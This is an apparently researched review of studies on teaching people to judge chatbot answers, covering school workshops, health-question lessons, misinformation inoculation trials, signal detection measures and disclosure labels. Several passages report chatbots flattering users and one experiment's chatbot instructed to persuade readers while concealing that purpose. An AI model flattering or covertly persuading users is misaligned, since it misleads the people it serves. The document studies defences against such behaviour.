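*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reported better results from a longer, more practical lesson, a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils in grades 8 and 9 (usually aged 13 to 15). The workshop first covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. Pupils then discussed common flaws in chatbot answers and practised in small groups. Each group took a goal and a ready-made prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary.

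Two days later, the pupils worked individually with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini, on six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. The researchers did not tell the pupils that half of these prompts left out important information and so were likely to produce a generic or incomplete answer.

| | Trained (76) | Untrained (40) |
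|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, in that their judgments depended more on whether the prompt was complete.

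The school's timetable, not random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, so the trained classes may have differed from the others beforehand. Clerc and colleagues found no reliable difference in the groups' initial attitudes to AI, but they had no measure of ability in science. They also analysed pupils' results as independent, although classmates share teachers and lessons. Treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Twenty-seven pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker pupils on average, their absence raised the trained group's score.

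Differences like these could easily produce a one-point advantage out of 20. They are less likely to explain the doubling in follow-up questions, because that increase is large and matches what the pupils had practised. That comparison is also imperfect, since it includes only pupils who accepted an incomplete prompt, and the workshop affected which pupils did. Still, the workshop probably changed how pupils used the chatbot two days later, though nobody knows whether the change lasted, and it may have slightly improved their answers.

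It is also unclear whether the trained pupils were better at recognising bad prompts. They accepted fewer prompts overall and scored higher at distinguishing complete prompts from incomplete ones, but the difference in scores was not significant (p = .150). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop instead helped pupils act on doubts they already had. This explanation fits well with what happened when pupils replaced a complete prompt with their own. Untrained pupils' answers were about four points worse than when they accepted a complete prompt. Trained pupils' answers showed no such drop, perhaps because they knew what a replacement had to include.

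### Deciding what to ask in the first place

Users can also avoid a bad answer by not asking the question. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this approach in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (2025). Their participants were Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch a 3-minute 40-second animation, view seven images with the same content, or read an infographic on healthy eating. The analysis included 592 people, after the researchers excluded 27 who failed fraud checks.

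Immediately afterwards, participants rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT health questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). Some questions were about general information, such as what gout is, while others required clinical judgment, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids.

| | Animation | Images | Healthy eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
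| Intention to ask higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT afterwards (out of 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Participants who watched the animation trusted ChatGPT less, but they became less willing to ask it only when the questions were riskier, which is consistent with discernment. For instance, they were about as willing as the control group to ask what a blood test measures, but less willing to ask ChatGPT to interpret the result. Judging a kind of question is also easier than judging an answer, because it requires no medical knowledge.

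However, no one in the trial had to decide whether to ask ChatGPT a real question about their health. Participants' intentions show that they understood the rule and could apply it to examples a few minutes later, but they may also have worked out which answers the researchers wanted. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't do what they intend. Someone who wakes up in pain at night may forget the animation, or remember it and ask ChatGPT anyway because no doctor is available.

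The trial also couldn't show whether people would be better off following the rule, which depends on how good ChatGPT's answer would have been and what they would do instead. The lesson reflected what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024, and Ayre and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since gained the ability to draw on real sources. A lesson that lists a chatbot's weaknesses needs frequent updating, or it will teach people to avoid questions that the chatbot now answers well.

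In another experiment, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some of the cards were specific to health, and some explained how the models work. Overall, people who saw the cards trusted AI less for health information, by 0.45 standard deviations, but were no more confident about when to rely on it. The cards increased confidence among people who had done well on a two-question test of AI knowledge. Among those who had done badly, they reduced trust more and did not change confidence. The experiment did not test whether anyone's decisions improved, and confident users may still be wrong.

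### Does AI literacy make people overconfident?

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland found that people who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were worse at judging their own performance. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. In the first of two experiments, 246 people got an average of 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5. In the second, 245 people with ChatGPT got 13.3 right and estimated 17.1, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for accurate estimates. (Another 207 people worked without AI, and they overestimated their scores by about as much.)

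Participants also rated their own AI literacy. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, with correlations of .21 and .20 in the two experiments. These correlations are weak and account for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The correlations with self-rated practical skill were smaller and not significant, and the correlation with self-rated critical appraisal of AI was significant only in the second experiment.

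Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item republished by the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. If AI literacy does cause overconfidence, courses in it might do harm. But the experiments can't show this, because the researchers compared people whose AI literacy already differed and didn't teach it to anyone. Those people may also have differed in enthusiasm for technology or general self-assurance.

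Self-assurance is a particular problem here because people who rate their own knowledge generously are likely to estimate their own scores generously too. In the first experiment, participants also rated their AI literacy after finishing the problems, so some may have rated it highly because they thought they had just done well. Fernandes and colleagues list the reliance on self-reports among their study's limitations.

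Other evidence suggests that such ratings are a poor measure of what people know. Verí combined three studies from a single research programme, with 2,765 participants in total, that compared self-rated AI literacy with scores on an objective test. The correlation was .055, with a confidence interval that included zero. Zhou and colleagues tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it, and found something closer to the opposite of the Aalto result. Among people who had seen only the standard disclaimer, those who understood language models less were more confident about when to rely on them.

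A better test would randomly assign people to a lesson and then ask how well they thought they had done. Puppart and Aru came close to this by asking pupils to rate their confidence in each answer. The lesson group averaged 3.58 out of 5 and the control group 3.67, so there was no sign that the lesson made pupils overconfident, although the trial was small. The lesson group did say they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so the lesson would have looked successful in a course evaluation based on self-reported learning.

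This problem affects many evaluations. For example, the role-playing tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) raised self-rated AI literacy, but trust in AI fell in both the tutorial and comparison groups. In the French school, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with the quality of their work (r = .01).

### Why the lessons had different results

| Study | Lesson | Practice with a chatbot | Delay before test | Random assignment | Main outcome |
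|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | No | None | Yes | Accepting right and wrong answers |
| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop, 2 hours | Yes | 2 days | No | Prompts, follow-up questions and judgments of answers |
| Ayre and colleagues | Animation, under 4 minutes, or seven images | No | None | Yes | Intention to ask health questions |
| Fernandes and colleagues | None | Brief try-out of the chat before the task | No lesson to forget | No lesson to assign | Accuracy of self-assessment |

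The French workshop was about 30 times as long as the Estonian text, which may explain part of the difference between their results, but probably not all of it. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when some of ChatGPT's suggestions were wrong, though their trial had no untrained group for comparison. The Australian animation was as short as the Estonian text and had a clear effect, but on intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Forgetting can't explain the difference between the French and Estonian results, because the French pupils were tested two days after their lesson and the Estonians immediately after reading the text.

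The method of assignment may explain some of the workshop's apparent effect, because the trained French classes may already have been better at science or more inclined to ask questions.

Practice is a more interesting possibility. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants relied heavily on a language model's advice from the start, following it 83% of the time in the first round of one experiment. When feedback showed them the right answers, they adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice. The French pupils got some experience of this kind when they predicted how a prompt would perform and then saw the result. The Estonians only read about other people's bad answers, and some of the Berlin students only heard that their aid could fail.

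The two groups of pupils also had different options once they became suspicious. An Estonian pupil who doubted ChatGPT had to solve the puzzle unaided, and those who tried did little better than chance. A French pupil could ask the chatbot another question. This difference may matter more than anything in the lessons, because the pupils' first reactions were fairly similar. In both studies, trained pupils were readier to reject the chatbot's answers, but neither study clearly shows that they were better at telling good answers from bad ones. Scepticism seems to have helped pupils who had an easy way to follow it up, and to have led those who didn't to reject good answers. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same lesson and then randomly assigning each person a working chatbot or a screenshot.

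None of the studies in the table tested whether a lesson protects people from flattery or persuasion. Clerc and colleagues explicitly left sycophancy out of their workshop. The only relevant tip in the Estonian text was to ask ChatGPT to evaluate a piece of writing instead of asking whether it is well written, which may nudge it towards "yes". But pupils had no occasion to use this advice in the puzzles.

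The standard explanation of language models, that they predict the next word, may not be much help here. It accounts quite well for invented references, but it leaves out a later stage in which developers train chatbots to give the kinds of replies that people prefer. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer flattering replies. Someone who has learned only that ChatGPT predicts the next word therefore has no particular reason to doubt its praise, even though they have reason to doubt its references.

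## What misinformation inoculation and media-literacy trials show

Trainers can also teach people how manipulation works without covering the technology. Psychologists have tried this since the early 1960s on subjects including health, politics and advertising, and in recent years they have focused on false news. There is no comparable body of trials for chatbots, so the best available evidence on whether such training improves judgment or only makes people more suspicious comes from trials on false news.

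### How inoculation works

In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine uses a weakened virus to build up resistance to disease. They would encounter an argument too weak to change their minds but strong enough to make them prepare a defence.

Inoculation starts with a threat, a warning that someone may try to mislead people. In a climate study described in *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, participants read that some political actors try to mislead the public about climate change. Next, people see a weakened form of the misleading argument, along with facts and reasoning that refute it. The threat should motivate them to defend their view, and the refutation gives them arguments for doing so. If the inoculation has worked, people who later meet the full-strength argument recognise it, remember or work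 out an answer, and change their minds less than they otherwise would. The climate study found that inoculation gave partial protection.

McGuire also gave some people only arguments in favour of what they already believed. They resisted a later attack less well than people who had practised against a weakened one.

Each of these early inoculations protected a single belief, and the trainer had to know in advance how someone would attack it. Many recent ones teach people to recognise techniques that false stories share, such as fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. Someone who has learned to spot fearmongering in a story about yoga should also spot it in a story about vaccines. *Media-literacy* training is broader still, and it doesn't need a threat or a weakened example. It can be a list of tips, such as looking up who published a surprising story, or a months-long course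 on judging sources and evidence.

### Separating better judgment from more doubt

Researchers usually test this training by asking people to rate the reliability of headlines. Lower ratings for false headlines may reflect either better discernment or a general distrust of headlines. Researchers can separate the two using *signal detection theory*, which psychologists also use to study memory and perception.

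In this theory, each headline gives a reader some impression of truthfulness. True headlines give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from true and false headlines overlap. The reader sets a threshold, called the *criterion*, and believes any headline whose impression exceeds it. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average impressions of true and false headlines, and it corresponds to discernment. A reader who only raises the criterion believes fewer headlines but gets no better at telling true ones from false ones.

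Let $H$ be the proportion of true items that someone accepts, and $F$ the proportion of false items. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2},$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity is $d'$. Response bias is $c$, which is positive for someone who leans towards rejecting items and negative for someone who leans towards accepting them.

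The same formulas apply to AI answers. For the three invented groups of AI users described earlier, they give these results.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Trained, discerning | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Trained, distrustful | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | +0.14 |

The untrained and distrustful groups tied on the simpler measure, which subtracts one percentage from the other. The distrustful group does somewhat worse on $d'$, because a fall from 90% to 60% spans a greater distance along the bell curve's horizontal axis than a fall from 60% to 30%. The discerning group accepts as many right answers as before, but its $c$ has also changed, because $c$ measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moved when wrong answers became less convincing. A change in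 measured bias therefore doesn't always mean that people have raised their threshold.

Average ratings can't separate sensitivity from bias. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, give an example from Higham's teaching. Higham moved from Canada, where the average essay got about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, and had to re-mark a batch of essays to bring the average down to about 62%, even though Higham's opinion of them hadn't changed.

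Subtracting the average rating of false headlines from that of true ones doesn't solve this, though it might seem to cancel out a general shift in ratings. Higham and colleagues modelled readers who all had the same sensitivity ($d' = 1$) but used a seven-point scale differently.

| Use of the scale | Average for true headlines | Average for false headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven points | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
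| Cautious, mostly low ratings | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

A lesson that only made readers more cautious would widen the gap by 18%, and one that only made them more emphatic would more than double it, so either would look as if it had improved discernment.

A better measure uses only the order of the ratings. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. (The curve is a graph of $H$ against $F$ for every cut-off on the scale.) Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1. Across the three rows above, the AUC varied by only 0.019.

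### The dispute over inoculation games

Much of the argument about discernment concerns two browser games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players spread false stories and try to gain followers without losing credibility. They use six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and applies three techniques to COVID-19. In early trials, players reportedly became better at spotting misinformation.

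In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed the data from five of these papers. The table shows some of their results. Their measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means people are more inclined to call news false.

| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
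| *Bad News*, 13,564 online players | .88 | .91 | −.09 | .04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 people | .73 | .75 | .07 | .24 |
| Tetris, 102 people | .70 | .71 | .03 | .07 |
| *Bad News*, 58 people | .88 | .88 | −.16 | .14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 people | .86 | .89 | .05 | .21 |
| Comparison group for *Go Viral!*, 235 people | .84 | .86 | .08 | .11 |

All four game groups became clearly more likely to call news false, but their discernment improved only slightly or not at all. The improvement in the largest group is hard to interpret because the true headlines came from major news events that many players would have known about, while the researchers had made up the false ones. *Go Viral!* players improved too, but so did the comparison group.

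*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) then reported four replications by students at the University of Victoria in Canada, with 353 participants. The original experiment had used only three true tweets and 18 false ones, while the students used eight true and 24 false. Among people who played *Bad News*, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, replicating the original finding. But their belief in true tweets also fell, by 0.51 standard deviations, and the game had no detectable effect on discernment.

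One trial seemed a clear exception. Iyengar and colleagues tested *Bad News* on 1,002 people in India, whose discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham checked this in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* by having 150 Indian participants judge the same headlines, with the order of the sets reversed for about half of them. They found no significant change in discernment or bias. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

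The inoculation researchers responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled data from 37,025 participants in 33 experiments. They found that both games and videos improved discernment and that neither increased response bias.

The two sides may disagree less about discernment than they seem to. In the reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, discernment did not fall in any group that played a game, and in most groups it rose by 0.01 to 0.03. Small trials would usually miss an effect that size, but a combined analysis of 37,025 people could detect it. The findings on bias are harder to reconcile, because several of the small trials found a marked shift towards disbelief after the games, while the large analysis found none.

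In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford notes that all 33 experiments in the larger analysis came from the inoculation researchers' own group, so they may share a flaw. For example, if the false headlines were unrealistically easy to recognise, people could learn to spot them without getting better at judging real news, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't help. Stafford doesn't claim to have found such a flaw, and the analysis moved him towards thinking that inoculation works.

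Inoculation probably improves discernment a little, at least on the headlines researchers choose. Inoculation games also seem to make many players more suspicious of everything, although Simchon and colleagues would disagree.

Feedback may reduce this side effect. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback to inoculation games. According to figures compiled by Seabrooke and colleagues, people who only played *Bad News* in one experiment shifted towards disbelief by 0.35 standard deviations, with no significant change in discernment. Those who also did the exercises shifted by 0.16, and their discernment improved by only 0.06. *Bad News* players see many manipulative posts, and without feedback on true ones they may learn to assume that posts in general are manipulative.

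Better judgment also has to affect what people do. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. Inoculated people found misinformation 0.36 standard deviations less credible and real information 0.20 standard deviations more credible, but they were not significantly less willing to share misinformation. The credibility result is consistent with better discernment, but also with people using the ends of the rating scale more, as in the last row of Higham and colleagues' example.

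### Spotting manipulation without spotting falsehood

Short videos can reach far more people than games. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes five such videos, each about a common manipulation technique. In a field test on YouTube, the researchers placed videos in advertising slots and gave viewers a one-question quiz within 24 hours. Viewers correctly named the technique about 5 to 10 percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen a video.

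Higham and colleagues object that every statement in the YouTube quiz was manipulative, so someone who had started to see manipulation everywhere would have scored well.

The same problem affects a more recent trial on Instagram, which van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. Prebunking means refuting misinformation before people encounter it. The researchers showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The weakened example was a fake headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, some users saw another invented headline and were asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma, which presents two options as if there were no others. Of those who had watched the video, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2%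 of a control group.

A difference of 21 points is a lot for a 19-second video, but it comes from 806 answers to one question. Only about 12% of the users who received the video watched at least half of it. The researchers invited only these users to answer, and fewer than 1% of those invited answered. The control group consisted of users born in April, July or October, whether or not they would have watched such a video. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already be better at recognising it.

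The control group also did worse than the 50% expected by chance. Perhaps many users didn't know what the two terms meant, in which case part of the benefit came from learning them. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a technique is only the first step in resisting it. They also counted clicks on a link to learn more, one of the few measures in these trials that didn't come from a questionnaire. The click rate was 0.31% among people who had watched the video and 0.11% in the control group.

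*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, a 2024 paper by Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, reports five studies with 7,286 people that used true and false headlines, some with emotional manipulation and some without. Inoculation helped people spot the emotional manipulation but did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their judgments of truth improved only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

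Someone who has learned to look for frightening language will suspect a true but alarming story about a dangerous drug and accept a dull false one, unless something reminds them to consider whether each story is true.

Even lessons about accuracy can have narrow effects. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that one such lesson made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action. The lesson made no meaningful difference to how they judged false statements on the other side of the debate, or true statements on either side.

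### How long the lesson lasts

Maertens and colleagues published five experiments with 11,759 Americans in 2025. Faunalytics, a research organisation for animal advocates, summarises them in *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*. The experiments tested the game *Bad News*, a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, and a video about emotional manipulation. Participants took tests immediately, after about ten days and after about 30 days.

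The effect of *Bad News* was no longer statistically significant after nine days. The text still seemed to have some effect after 30 days, but the evidence was inconclusive. The video's effect lasted for the full 30 days, and a 30-second version worked as well as one nearly two minutes long. All three effects faded fastest in the first few days.

People who remembered more of the lesson resisted misinformation better later on, and their motivation to resist mattered less. The results of "booster" lessons, which some participants received after about ten days, fit this pattern. In the final video experiment, a booster that repeated how to spot manipulation preserved all of the original effect at 30 days. A booster that repeated only the threat preserved about 86%, as did showing the original video again. This difference may not be reliable, because it is modest and up to 60% of participants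 had dropped out of one of the experiments by then. If it is reliable, a reminder should repeat what to look for, but the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes repeats only the threat.

Van der Linden and colleagues repeated their question on Instagram after five months and found a 22-point difference, about the same as before. They suggest that people remember a lesson about one technique more easily than one about several, which might also explain why the effect of *Bad News*, which covers six techniques, wore off so quickly. But the second set of answers probably came from different users, and only 244 people who had watched the video responded. If those who remembered it were more likely to answer, the effect would appear to last longer than it did.

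### Ten tips or four months of lessons

Media-literacy training ranges from a one-minute list of tips to a full school course. In 2020, Guess and colleagues tested the short kind, using tips modelled on a Facebook campaign that had run in 14 countries. The tips widened the gap between people's belief in mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in a representative sample of Americans and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. The effect was still measurable several weeks later in the United States but not in India. The tips had no effect in a mostly rural area of northern India.

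Belief in mainstream headlines also fell, though by less than belief in false ones. Higham and colleagues' example shows that caution alone can produce this pattern, so part of the 26.5% may come from caution rather than discernment.

In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues tested a much longer programme in the Indian state of Bihar. Working with a state agency, they randomly assigned about 13,500 students in 583 villages to a four-month classroom course on health misinformation or to a comparison group. Students who took the course became better at telling true information from false, and so did their parents. The students' improvement was still there four months after the course ended, and it extended to political stories, which the course had not covered.

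The Bihar course lasted months, which may explain why it worked in rural India where a list of tips had failed, but the two trials also differed in many other ways. The course taught young people in person, alongside classmates and with a government agency's backing, while the tips went to adults who may rarely have used social media. A trial that gave some of the same students a short version of the course would better test whether length matters. Still, the Bihar result is the best evidence here that people can learn discernment, keep it for months and apply it to a subject they were not taught.

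### Chatbots as teachers

Inoculation usually gives everyone the same refutation, whatever they already believe. A chatbot could instead argue with each person and respond to what they say. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o chatbot that put forward common misconceptions and guided users towards refuting them.

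The 61 people in the analysis each went through four topics, such as dental hygiene and binge drinking. For each topic, they first rated their certainty about a true claim on a 15-point scale. They then prepared by talking to the chatbot, writing refutations, or reading an essay in favour of the claim, or had no preparation, and rated their certainty again. Finally, they read a persuasive but false essay against the claim and gave a last rating.

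| Preparation | Change in certainty after the false essay | Change over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | −0.50 | −1.35 |

People who had talked to the chatbot lost much less certainty after reading the false essay than people with no preparation, and in a direct comparison the difference was significant (p = .001). But the overall difference across the four conditions was not significant (p = .09). It was also not significant in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and topics, where the chatbot's advantage over no preparation shrank to 0.32 points. Measured over the whole lesson, people who had only read an essay kept the most certainty, though no pair of conditions differed significantly. Szabó and colleagues describe their method as effective, but "promising" would be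 fairer given these results.

A much larger trial suggests that conversation may not add much. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave 5,432 American voters AI-written material shortly before the 2024 presidential election, either as an article or through a chatbot. Some of it refuted rumours about fraud or errors in the electoral roll, while a control group got material on other topics. Both the article and the chatbot reduced belief in the rumours, and the effect was still there when the researchers questioned people again after the election. The article worked about as well as the chatbot. (Only a tenth of participants were assigned to articles, so the trial could have missed a small difference.)

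In both trials the chatbot taught the participants, and the misinformation came in ordinary written articles. The trials show that a chatbot can help people resist misinformation in articles, but they provide no evidence that people can resist a chatbot itself.

### What carries over to persuasive and flattering chatbots

A fact-checker can prepare one refutation of a false news story for thousands of readers because they all see the same story. A chatbot makes its argument in private and may write it for one person, so nobody else knows which claims need refuting. Szabó and colleagues' participants had an easier task because the false essays relied on the same misconceptions that the lessons had covered. Inoculation can protect people against related claims. In the election trial, it also reduced belief in rumours that the material hadn't addressed, though these were still about American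 elections.

Someone who remembers a good refutation can dismiss a headline, but a chatbot can reply by conceding the point and switching to a different argument. An inoculated user would need to keep producing new answers or be willing to end the conversation. Researchers have begun to test advance briefings against manipulative chatbots, and the misinformation trials can't replace those tests.

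Another problem with teaching people to spot manipulation techniques is that a persuasive chatbot may not use any of the ones taught. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people largely by making many checkable claims quickly, and accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. A user looking for fearmongering would find little to object to. Prompting people to think about accuracy, which helped in Pennycook and colleagues' studies, wouldn't help much either if the claims were true but one-sided. Users would need to learn to notice what the chatbot leaves out, which none of these trials taught.

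Inoculation also protects whatever belief someone starts with. Researchers have mostly chosen true beliefs, such as that exercise benefits mental health, but a chatbot user may start with a false one. If that user has learned to treat any challenge as an attack, they will mistake a chatbot's good correction for the manipulation they were warned about.

Flattery fits the original theory poorly because it agrees with the user's belief instead of attacking it. Someone expecting an attack would have no reason to become suspicious when the chatbot says they were right to be angry with their sister.

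Drawing on experience of teaching AI courses, Komissarov (2026) nevertheless proposes inoculating people against flattery in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*. Komissarov argues that students need to be misled by an AI themselves, because hearing that it happens is not enough, and suggests that this may take longer than a short video or game. The Berlin experiments with faulty aids support the first claim. But Komissarov has only informal observations of students and describes the approach as untested on AI. The evidence that active lessons work better than passive ones is also weaker than the proposal implies. The effects of *Bad News* wore off faster than those of a video, and reading did at least as well as conversation in the election trial.

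A lesson of this kind would have to protect the user's willingness to be wrong rather than a particular belief. For instance, students could describe a quarrel to a chatbot from their own side, then start a new conversation and describe it from the other person's. If the chatbot sided with the narrator both times, they would have a weakened example of flattery and its refutation in a few minutes. To test whether the lesson improved their judgment, researchers would have to show students both deserved and undeserved praise. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake of the early *Bad News* trials and count students who had stopped believing any compliment as successes.

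## Warning users that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them

Inoculation warns people before a conversation that the other side may try to change their minds, and it also gives them a refutation. Forewarning gives only the warning, so people have to come up with any counter-arguments themselves. One advantage of forewarning for chatbots is that the trainer doesn't need to know in advance which arguments the chatbot will use.

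The usual explanation of why forewarning might work is the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. It holds that people have ideas about why and how others try to persuade them, and that they treat a message differently once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade. A customer who learns that a mattress seller earns commission may *discount* the seller's advice, giving it less weight without examining it, or *counter-argue*, looking for flaws in the advice and recalling facts that point the other way. Discounting takes little effort but reduces the influence of good advice as much as bad. Counter-arguing takes more effort but could in principle help people separate strong arguments from weak ones.

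It is useful for users to know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, even if every claim it makes is true. A chatbot instructed to promote a policy will produce eight arguments for it whether the policy is good or bad, so users can learn little about the balance of evidence from seeing eight arguments. A warning about the chatbot's motive could stop users from treating its selection of arguments as impartial, which is the mistake people made in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle.

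### Labels that only identify the AI

An "AI-generated" label identifies a message's source but not its purpose. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani et al., 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each read a GPT-4o message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

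The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed that increase by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it. The label called the AI an "expert", which may have offset any loss of credibility, so this experiment alone doesn't show that a plainer label would fail.

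A later experiment used a plainer label in a live chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. Another was told that they were talking to an AI, on a card before the chat and in banners throughout it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label greater than 3.7 points in either direction.

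The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98–99% knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The result is relevant to Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. That rule may have other benefits, but it can't be expected to make chatbots less persuasive.

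Labels can work on other kinds of content. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the evidence. But learning who wrote an argument for building more houses doesn't change how good the argument is.

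### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label with more information. The added text stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change the reader's opinion, quoted those instructions, named the position the chatbot would argue for, and warned that it would not admit this during the conversation. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. The disclosure's estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

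People who read the disclosure reported 0.49 points more counter-arguing on a seven-point scale and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't become significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0). These results look more like arguing than disengaging. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counter-arguing only after measuring attitudes, so some people may have inferred from their unchanged opinion that they had argued back.

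These results seem to conflict with those of Velez and colleagues, whose participants readily recognised an openly persuasive chatbot and still moved towards its view by 0.36 standard deviations. Timing may explain the difference. The British participants knew the chatbot's purpose before they started reading, whereas Velez and colleagues measured suspicion after the conversation. Someone who works out the purpose halfway through has already taken in several arguments as neutral information. Researchers could test this explanation by giving people the same disclosure at the beginning, middle or end of a conversation.

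A disclosure this specific requires someone to reveal the chatbot's instructions. A campaign that wants to hide its purpose won't reveal them voluntarily, and a training course can't teach users what they are. For training, it matters more whether a warning about chatbots in general also works.

### A general warning before a political conversation

The best evidence comes from two experiments with 3,208 Americans in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their warning, one short paragraph, explained that language models can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced. It added that, besides containing unintentional errors, their outputs can serve purposes other than informing the user. Someone can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and they may then select information that favours one side.

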